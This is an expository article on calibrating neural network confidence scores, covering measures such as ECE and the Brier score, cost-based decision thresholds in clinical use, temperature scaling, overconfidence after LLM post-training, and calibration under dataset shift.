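# Calibration of neural network confidence in systems of several models and in decision support for clinicians

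## What calibration is and why later decisions depend on it

A neural network that classifies its inputs usually produces an answer and a *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be the probability that the answer is right. *Calibration* is the agreement between the network's confidence and how often its answers are right. In a calibrated network, 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other value. If fewer than 80% are right, the network is overconfident, and if more are right, it is underconfident.

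A network's confidence matters when another model or a person uses it to make a decision; someone who only wants the answer can ignore it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives several examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if its obstacle detector has low confidence. When a diagnostic network has low confidence, a doctor should make the diagnosis instead. A speech recogniser's output is combined with that of a language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is. In these examples, the network is a *component*, and the *system* is everything that produces the final decision, including people. Whoever or whatever receives the confidence can seldom inspect the network and acts on the number as given, so a wrong number can lead to a bad decision by the system even when the network's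 answer is right.

### Where the number comes from

The commonest source is the softmax function. For each possible class the network computes a raw score z, called a logit, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The network's answer is the class with the largest p, and that p is its confidence. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network gives the first class with confidence 0.84. The formula turns any three scores into numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do, so one has to measure whether those numbers match actual frequencies.

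The largest p also does not reflect how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, does. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same probability. Outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same top probability, but their entropies (with natural logarithms) are 0.67 and 0.95. Entropy can rank inputs by uncertainty, but it is not a probability of being right, so it has to be converted to one before calibration applies.

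Confidence is harder to measure in language models because they produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and the same correct answer has many wordings, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the answer is right. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question, its full answer and a request for a score from 0 to 100, which the experimenters divide by 100. Alternatively, they have the model judge the answer true or false and use the probability of the token for "True". One can also run the model on the same question many times and count what share of the answers agree in meaning. A researcher with access to the network's internal activations can train a readout that estimates confidence from them. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026)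 uses a linear probe, which takes the vector h of activations at the last token and computes σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits w and b to answers already marked right or wrong.

Which of these methods a system can use depends on its access to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for medical consultation, of which 11 need only the model's text and 16 need its internals. Anyone who builds on a closed commercial model may be limited to the 11 that need only text.

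### Measuring calibration

Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p that it gives. This is a statement about groups of answers. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single answer with confidence 0.7 is either right, and the number is off by 0.3, or wrong, and it is off by 0.7. Ten such answers of which seven are right are perfectly calibrated.

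In practice a network rarely gives exactly the same number twice, so evaluators put answers with similar confidence into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. The usual diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, and a dramatic gap may concern a handful of inputs. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) corrects for this by weighting each bin by its size:

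ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n the total, accₘ the share of the bin's answers that are right and confₘ their mean confidence. An ECE of 0.04 means that confidence and accuracy differ by four percentage points on average.

ECE is widely used in this literature, but it is rather fragile. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, calls it a biased and inconsistent estimator because its value depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. Wide bins hide errors that cancel, and narrow bins hold too few answers to average out the noise. ECE is also unstable when computed without bins. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, ask that a tiny change in the predictions not cause a large change in the measured error, and ECE fails that test. For example, a model that gives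 0.5 to every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of 0. If its confidence rises to 0.5001 on the right answers and falls to 0.4999 on the wrong ones, a change no user would notice, the exact ECE jumps to about 0.5. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore deserve little weight, particularly if the evaluators used different bins.

Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It lacks *discrimination*, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

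The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting, is sensitive to both. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

with yᵢ equal to 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The score splits into three terms, reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so (confusingly) low is good. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy a, and equals a(1 − a).

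In real networks, improving either calibration or discrimination can worsen the other. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, trained an image classifier on a standard set of pictures in 100 classes. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards softened targets instead of full certainty, improved calibration, with ECE falling from 19.1% to 5.8%, but worsened discrimination, with AUROC falling from 85.2% to 81.5%. The researchers suspect that such methods lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

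The method used to get a confidence number from a language model can matter as much as the model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared three methods on 1,500 factual questions, using one 30-billion-parameter model. They measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap. Agreement among 16 sampled answers had an error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825. The stated number had an error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559, and the true/false probability had an error of 0.700 and an AUROC of 0.596. These two AUROCs are little better than chance because both methods gave almost every answer a value near one of the extremes. The results cover one model and one kind of question, and the ranking does not hold everywhere. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons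 of stated and token-based confidence that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which method does better can depend on how the comparison is set up, even for the same answers.

### Three models on 1,000 inputs

An invented example keeps the quantities apart. Three models classify the same 1,000 inputs.

Model A gets 950 of 1,000 inputs right and assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every answer. Model B gets 800 right and assigns 0.80 to every answer. Model C also gets 800 right, but it assigns 0.95 to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 0.575 to the other 400, of which 230 are right.

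| Model | Right answers | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0.99 throughout | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.049 |
| B | 800 | 0.80 throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| C | 800 | 0.95 or 0.575 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 |

A is the most accurate and the only one that is miscalibrated. It also has the best Brier score, so a good Brier score does not show that a model is calibrated. Almost all of A's score of 0.049 is the uncertainty term, 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and its miscalibration adds only 0.04² = 0.0016. B and C are equally accurate and both calibrated, and their Brier scores differ by the resolution term, 0.034.

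Suppose an engineer who will tolerate a 3% error rate among unchecked answers has the system defer, that is, pass the input to another model or a person, whenever confidence is below 0.97. Model A's confidence is never below 0.97, so all 1,000 answers go through, including the 50 errors, and the error rate is 5%. The engineer has no sign of this because the rule is working as written. Recalibration could lower A's confidence from 0.99 to 0.95, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data. The rule would then defer all 1,000 inputs. This would be expensive, and the rule still could not separate the 50 errors from the correct answers, but A's confidence would match its accuracy.

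B has the same defect without the miscalibration. Any threshold defers all of its inputs or none. If the budget allows 400 deferrals, someone has to choose the 400 at random, and they will contain about 80 of the 200 errors. With C, a threshold of 0.9 selects the 400 doubtful inputs, which contain 170 of the 200 errors. The model keeps the other 600, a *coverage* of 60%, and is right on 95% of them. If the second stage is right on 90% of whatever reaches it, the system built on C gets 570 + 360 = 930 right and the system built on B gets 480 + 360 = 840. (The second stage may of course find C's leftovers harder than a random 400, which would narrow the gap.)

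Model A would still have scored 950 without any deferral. Good confidence estimates help a system make better use of its components' accuracy, and let the designer know in advance how much the system will gain, but they can't replace that accuracy.

### From a probability to a decision

The engineer's 0.97 came from a tolerated error rate. More often a threshold should come from costs. Let p be the probability of some event that calls for action, say that a scan shows a tumour. For a network that answers yes or no, p is its confidence when the answer is yes and 1 minus its confidence when the answer is no. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

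p > F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula for the decision threshold that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. Elkan concludes that it can be right to act as if one thing were true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If missing a tumour costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for further tests is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A network that answers "no tumour" with confidence 0.98 assigns a 2% probability to a tumour, which is above the threshold, so the patient should come back for more tests.

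The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer people's values from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The argument so far assumes that p is the true probability, but the receiver has only the network's number. If that number is calibrated, the receiver can use the same threshold. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being without one in the rain. With a perfect forecaster, the person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecaster is imperfect but calibrated, and the person has no other information, the best policy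 is still to carry it whenever the forecast is at least 10%.

Simeone gives a short proof that covers any set of actions and losses. It groups all inputs by the number the network gives. In the group with 0.3, calibration means that the event happens 30% of the time, so the average loss computed from 0.3 for each action equals its true average loss in that group. The action with the lowest computed loss in each group therefore also has the lowest true average loss, and no other rule that sees only the number can do better. The receiver can also calculate the average loss of its decisions in advance. The guarantee holds on average, not for each input, and it is of little use for a model like B, which puts all inputs in one group.

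If the predicted probability is not calibrated, the effective threshold changes. For example, if a screening network underestimates small risks by a factor of three, patients to whom it gives a 1% risk have tumours 3% of the time. A hospital that follows the rule "act above 1%" then in effect acts above 3%. That threshold is right if a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm (97/3). The hospital had settled on 99 times, so its decisions now follow a ratio that nobody chose or documented.

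*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real shift in the other direction, using two statistical risk scores rather than neural networks. British doctors used a 20% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease as the threshold for treating a patient as high-risk. QRISK2, which is well calibrated, puts 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above that threshold. NICE Framingham, which overestimates risk, puts 206 above it. In two million patients, QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. NICE Framingham was therefore, if anything, slightly better at ranking patients by risk, and someone comparing the scores on discrimination alone would have chosen it even though it nearly doubled the number of men selected for treatment.

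A shift of this kind can make using a model worse than using none. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, uses *net benefit*, which at a threshold t is the share of patients who are true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Using the model is better than treating nobody exactly when the rate of disease among the patients it flags is above t, and better than treating everybody exactly when the rate among the unflagged patients is below t. A model that overestimates risk flags more healthy people, which lowers the rate of disease in the flagged group. If that rate falls below t, the clinic would do better to treat no one than to use the model.

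A single fixed decision does not require a fully calibrated model, since the user can learn from outcomes how to interpret its forecasts. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), the true probability is 0.2 when the forecast is 0.4 and 0.8 when the forecast is 0.6, and a user who has seen enough outcomes will correct for this. Elkan recommends a similar approach for a type of classifier that ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, which is to find a threshold that works by trial. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, among all recalibrated versions of a risk model that ranks patients correctly, net benefit is greatest exactly when the model is calibrated at the decision threshold. Calibration at other risk levels does not affect that decision.

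Translating miscalibrated confidence scores takes a record of outcomes, which a doctor with a new tool does not have. Users must also do it separately when errors have different consequences for them. For example, people use the same rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella, hold a garden party or run the sprinklers, and each decision needs its own threshold. A second model that multiplies or averages the scores has no single threshold to adjust, because it uses all of their values. Calibrating the original model corrects the scores once for all users.

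A good ECE does not guarantee good treatment decisions. Suppose a network answers "no tumour" with confidence 0.995 for a group of patients, and that answer is right 97.5% of the time. The gap is two percentage points, which would count as excellent in most evaluations. But the risk of a tumour is 2.5%, while the network's confidence implies 0.5%. The treatment threshold of 1% lies between them, so every tumour in that group goes untreated. With more than two classes, the common form of ECE has the further limitation that it checks only the top answer. Lane notes that a classifier can pass that check while its probabilities for the less likely classes are wrong, and those may be the classes with severe consequences.

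### Calibration, generalisation and adversarial robustness

Calibration is one of three parts of reliability that people tend to confuse. *Generalisation* is how accurate a model is on data outside its training set. *Calibration* is whether its confidence matches that accuracy, high or low. *Adversarial robustness* is how accurate it stays when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. Model A generalises better than model B but is worse calibrated, and the table does not show how either would perform under attack.

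Calibration, like accuracy, depends on both the model and the population of inputs. Suppose B's 1,000 inputs consist of 500 easy ones, of which it gets 480 right, and 500 hard ones, of which it gets 320 right. Its constant confidence of 0.80 matches its overall accuracy, but is 16 points too low on the easy half and 16 points too high on the hard half. If it receives only hard inputs, it is badly overconfident, even though the network hasn't changed. Gopalan and Hu raise the same worry about a disease model that is calibrated over all patients but not for a small group with a particular medical history.

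*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use. Simeone describes two forms. The mix of cases may change, as when a screening programme moves to a region with more disease, or the evidence that each case produces may change, as when a clinic buys a new scanner. Either can harm accuracy and calibration, though not necessarily by the same amount. An adversarial attack differs from shift because someone deliberately chooses the inputs to target the model, so error rates measured on ordinary data put no limit on how many answers with confidence 0.99 will be wrong under attack.

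## Image classifiers that became more accurate and less calibrated

Guo and colleagues recount that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two possible answers. By 2017 networks were far more accurate, but most of those Guo and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, some badly.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested classifiers on six sets of images and four sets of documents. The images ranged from CIFAR-10, small colour pictures in ten classes, to ImageNet, with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Part of each set was kept for fitting corrections, and expected calibration error (ECE) was measured with 15 bins on a separate test set. Before correction, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. The difference between older and newer designs was largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.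 LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

The networks had ECEs below 1% on two data sets, photographs of house numbers and a collection of Reuters news articles. They were wrong on only 2% and 3% of these inputs, respectively, and a network that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than two percentage points on average.

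Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks and found that ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet or widened its layers, even though such changes can reduce errors. Batch normalisation, which steadies the activations inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked, but developers had been using less and less weight decay. The researchers do not claim that these experiments establish causes, but they propose a mechanism.

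### Why training produces overconfidence

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the *log loss*. For each training example, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right class. Suppose the raw scores are 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is right. Softmax gives that class a probability of 0.87, so the loss is 0.14. If training doubles the scores to 8, 4 and 0, the predicted class stays the same, but p rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. Training therefore continues to push the scores apart even after the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, because greater confidence still reduces the loss.

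The same change can do harm on new images. If each of 100 test images has scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is right for 80 of them and the second for the other 20, the average loss is 0.54. Doubling the scores raises it to 0.82, because an error made with confidence 0.98 adds much more to the loss than one made with 0.87. Accuracy is still 80%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 7 points to 18. With these scores, doubling reduces the average loss only if more than about 94% of the answers are right, as is easily the case for training images that the network has memorized.

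Guo and colleagues observed a 110-layer ResNet become more accurate and less calibrated late in its training on CIFAR-100. Its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss rose. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse but did not reduce its accuracy. A developer who cares only about accuracy would reasonably keep the later, more overconfident version.

The mechanism implies that calibration depends on the gap between training and test accuracy. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this by training networks to tell cars from trucks. Early in training, a network trained on 10,000 images had a test error above 20% but an ECE below 0.05. Its training error was about as high as its test error, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. By the end, it made almost no training errors, most of its confidence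 values fell in the top bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error. Networks that received fresh images throughout training stayed well calibrated. Across several architectures, the difference between training and test ECE was no larger than the difference between training and test error. This is an empirical pattern, and the researchers say it has exceptions.

Stopping training before the model becomes overconfident may reduce its accuracy. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of classifier, that calibration and discrimination are best at different strengths of regularisation (penalties such as weight decay). It therefore recommends training for discrimination and correcting the calibration afterwards.

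### Temperature scaling and its rivals

The correction that Guo and colleagues recommend is temperature scaling. With T for the positive number that divides the raw scores, softmax becomes

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

If a network gives three classes scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 87% at temperature T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third, while a T below 1 makes the network more confident. Changing T doesn't change which score is largest, so the chosen class and the accuracy stay the same. An engineer finds T by minimising the log loss on the held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second.

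Vector scaling multiplies each class's score by a number specific to that class and adds a constant. Matrix scaling makes each class's new score depend on all the old scores. The table gives ECE in per cent before and after each correction.

| Data | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
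| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| Reuters | three-layer text network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

After temperature scaling, the ResNet had a lower ECE on CIFAR-100 than LeNet and was still more accurate. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, so most of the ResNet's miscalibration was evidently in the scale of its logits. Vector scaling learned almost equal multipliers for every class, which gave nearly the same solution. Matrix scaling failed because it overfit. It has 10,100 parameters when there are 100 classes, and CIFAR-100 had only 5,000 held-out images for fitting them. With 1,000 classes, it has about a million parameters.

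Guo and colleagues concluded that simple corrections work best, but larger tests have since qualified this. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. A version of matrix scaling with penalties adapted to the number of examples and classes had the best average rank on tasks with more than two classes. On the image tasks, it beat nearly 95% of its competitors on average. Plain matrix scaling still overfitted and was hardly better than temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues were therefore right that flexible corrections can overfit, but such corrections can work when penalties limit the overfitting.

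All these methods treat the held-out labels as the truth, but some inputs have no single correct label. Dermatologists may disagree about a skin lesion, and a data set usually records only the majority vote. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed an example with three groups of inputs. In one group, annotators choose one class 70% of the time and another 30%, so the vote always goes to the first. Temperature scaling on the voted labels gave T = 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the voted labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn in the annotators' actual proportions. Fitting the temperature to individual annotations instead of votes avoids this problem, and one annotation per example was enough on the paper's benchmarks.

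Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that labelling errors harm recalibration more than they harm training. A fitted temperature may also be wrong once the data change.

### Later image models

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Contrary to the trend of 2017, some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolutions, the small filters that LeNet and ResNet slide across an image. Within most families, larger models were still more accurate and somewhat worse calibrated, but calibration also differed between families. The amount of data used in the first stage of training did not explain these differences. For one ResNet-based model, increasing it from 1.3 million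 to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185. The researchers suspect that architecture matters, though they did not isolate its effect.

They also asked which model to choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. In their test, a system could abstain for a fixed penalty when confidence was low. The more accurate model incurred a lower total penalty at all abstention rates up to 70%. However, its accuracy was eight percentage points higher, while its ECE was less than one point worse. The test also fixed the share of inputs on which the system abstained, so only the order of the confidence values mattered. Miscalibration would do more harm to a system with a fixed threshold, like the engineer's 0.97.

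Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, combined several image models and noticed that the individual models were often slightly underconfident rather than overconfident. One of them was a ResNet, so architecture alone does not determine whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The researchers guess that the cause is label smoothing, which softens the training targets and also lowered confidence in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

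The underconfidence can be large. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network, classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Two other recent models, BEiT and EVA, were also underconfident. These results contradict the hope raised by Minderer and colleagues that accuracy and calibration would keep improving together. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt, like the ResNet of 2017, was both more accurate and better calibrated after correction.

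The ranking of architectures did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, and the convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than the transformers. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections on these images, although more elaborate methods had beaten it on ImageNet. Hospitals therefore have little reason to rely on calibration results from everyday photographs.

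### What post-training does to language models

In language models, the trade-off often appears between two stages of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that people or automatic checks score highly.

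Base models are often well calibrated, even over the meaning of whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning, and explained the calibration through the log loss. A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers. Training should make this easy improvement if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that first reason at length, because they cannot estimate those probabilities before reasoning. It also does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Experiments with models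 of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters agreed with these predictions.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1% and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.066 to 0.167. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.1% and ECE from 0.062 to 0.421. Post-training caused most of the increase in ECE, and the chat format added an average of 2.7 percentage points. The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident it is therefore improves calibration without retraining.

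The effect on high-confidence errors matters most for a system that defers only when confidence is low. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Errors with confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. For the same Llama model, they rose from 38 to 596, and ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Accuracy fell in this test from 55.3% to 45.6%, but a drop of 10 points cannot account for a 24-point rise in ECE. Agreement among sampled answers also became nearly useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.51. Temperature scaling would be a poor remedy for that, because the wrong answers are now about as consistent as the right ones.

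Post-training does not have to worsen calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to what developers measure. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), models that had already gone through reinforcement learning had an average ECE of 0.034 after further supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.135 for a version given more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward is suitable. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks. The comparisons by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues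 and Huang and colleagues cover open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, so they do not show how well the strongest commercial models are calibrated.

### How far ECE can be trusted

Nearly all these findings rely on ECE, and the measure itself can produce part of any difference in ECE. Minderer and colleagues show that noise in small bins raises the estimate by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 answers in a bin, the gap between confidence and measured accuracy will average about 0.07 when the true accuracy in the bin is 70%, and about 0.035 when it is 95%. Small bins therefore inflate ECE less for more accurate models. In one family of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depending only on the number of bins.

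The main result of 2017 holds despite this criticism. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected ECE of at most about 1.5% by chance, while LeNet and the ResNet differed by almost 12 points. Finer comparisons are unreliable, such as the one between temperature scaling (1.26%) and vector scaling (1.32%). Those two scores are indistinguishable, and a perfectly calibrated network might do no better.

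The usual form of ECE checks only the top answer, so it can be 0 even when the other probabilities are wrong. Suppose a network gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and in such cases they are right 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. Its ECE is 0, but a doctor who relies on its probabilities would rule out the third diagnosis before the second, although the third is twice as likely. Lane distinguishes this top-answer calibration from two stricter kinds. Class-wise calibration checks each class's probability separately, and full calibration requires all the probabilities to be right together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include all four options in their ECE, while Huang and colleagues include only the answer given, so their figures for Llama are not comparable.

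Averages can also hide differences between subgroups, as with model B, whose errors on easy and hard inputs cancelled out. Lane describes a diagram that splits each bin into two groups of inputs whose accuracies differ as much as possible. The diagram reveals such cancellation, but making it requires the inputs' features, which the user of a finished model may not have.

Minderer and colleagues checked their results against the Brier score and the log loss, and found much the same ordering of model families. Berta and colleagues go further and argue against ranking recalibration methods by ECE at all. A correction that uses only a network's output cannot add information about the input, so it cannot improve the part of the Brier score that reflects discrimination. If the score falls after recalibration, calibration must therefore have improved. Methods that sort answers into bins and give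 each bin a single confidence do well on ECE, but in Berta and colleagues' experiments they often worsened the Brier score, because they erase differences in confidence between answers in the same bin.

This argument applies only to corrections of the same network. Between two networks, a lower Brier score may reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration, as it did for model A. Minderer and colleagues therefore compare accuracy and calibration together. They found that using a different version of ECE rarely changed which models no other model beat on both. Lane recommends estimating the uncertainty of a single figure, for instance by recomputing it on many random resamples of the test data.

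## Image classifiers on degraded and adversarial inputs

Guo and colleagues measured calibration on test images from the same collections as the training images, but a camera in daily use also produces blurred, dark and grainy pictures. To test confidence on such pictures, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of severity (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019).

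The comparison covered seven ways of getting confidence from a ResNet. The simplest uses the softmax output unchanged. Temperature scaling adjusts that output with a temperature fitted on undistorted images. Dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and averages the probabilities. An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. The other three methods also add randomness to the network, two of them only in its last layer, and none matched the ensemble at the median.

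Accuracy and calibration worsened under every method as the distortions became more severe. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE, in per cent, over all the distorted versions of each data set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
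| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction, but it left a gap of 18 points or more between confidence and accuracy on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets. A single temperature fitted on clear images cannot do much better. For example, a corrected network might have 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90 on clear images, but 60% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.80 on blurred ones. A higher temperature would remove the 20-point gap on blurred images but make the network underconfident on clear ones.

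Ensembles probably do better because separately trained networks tend to agree on clear images and disagree on blurred ones, so averaging lowers confidence roughly where accuracy has fallen. Size does not explain the advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

The ranking did not hold for every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on online adverts and simulated changes in the data by replacing categories at random. Temperature scaling made calibration worse in this test, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble's median ECE was 10.0%.

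### Real changes of data

Results on artificially distorted images do not always hold for the changes that occur in hospitals and with field cameras. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts. These included mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife pictures from new locations. Ensembles of only three networks were again better calibrated than single networks. Networks adapted from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were also better calibrated. A comparison of model sizes indicated that this was due to the earlier training rather than to size.

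For a single network, the best correction was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to fit the temperature, at about one texture for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, and ordinary temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift. A network cannot be right about a texture that belongs to none of its classes, so the extra images presumably raise the fitted temperature and lower confidence on all images. That would also explain why calibration on unshifted images got worse in several tasks. A hospital that changes scanners may therefore have to choose whether to calibrate confidence for images from the old scanner or the new one.

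The textures often did harm in ensembles, where averaging already lowers confidence. Fitting an ordinary temperature to each network before averaging worked best there.

Penso calibrates a classifier for a new setting using unlabeled images from it. The method estimates accuracy in the new setting from accuracy in the old one and the differences between the two sets of images, then adjusts confidence to match that estimate. The thesis reports better calibration than earlier methods of this kind, which often failed when the two settings differed a lot.

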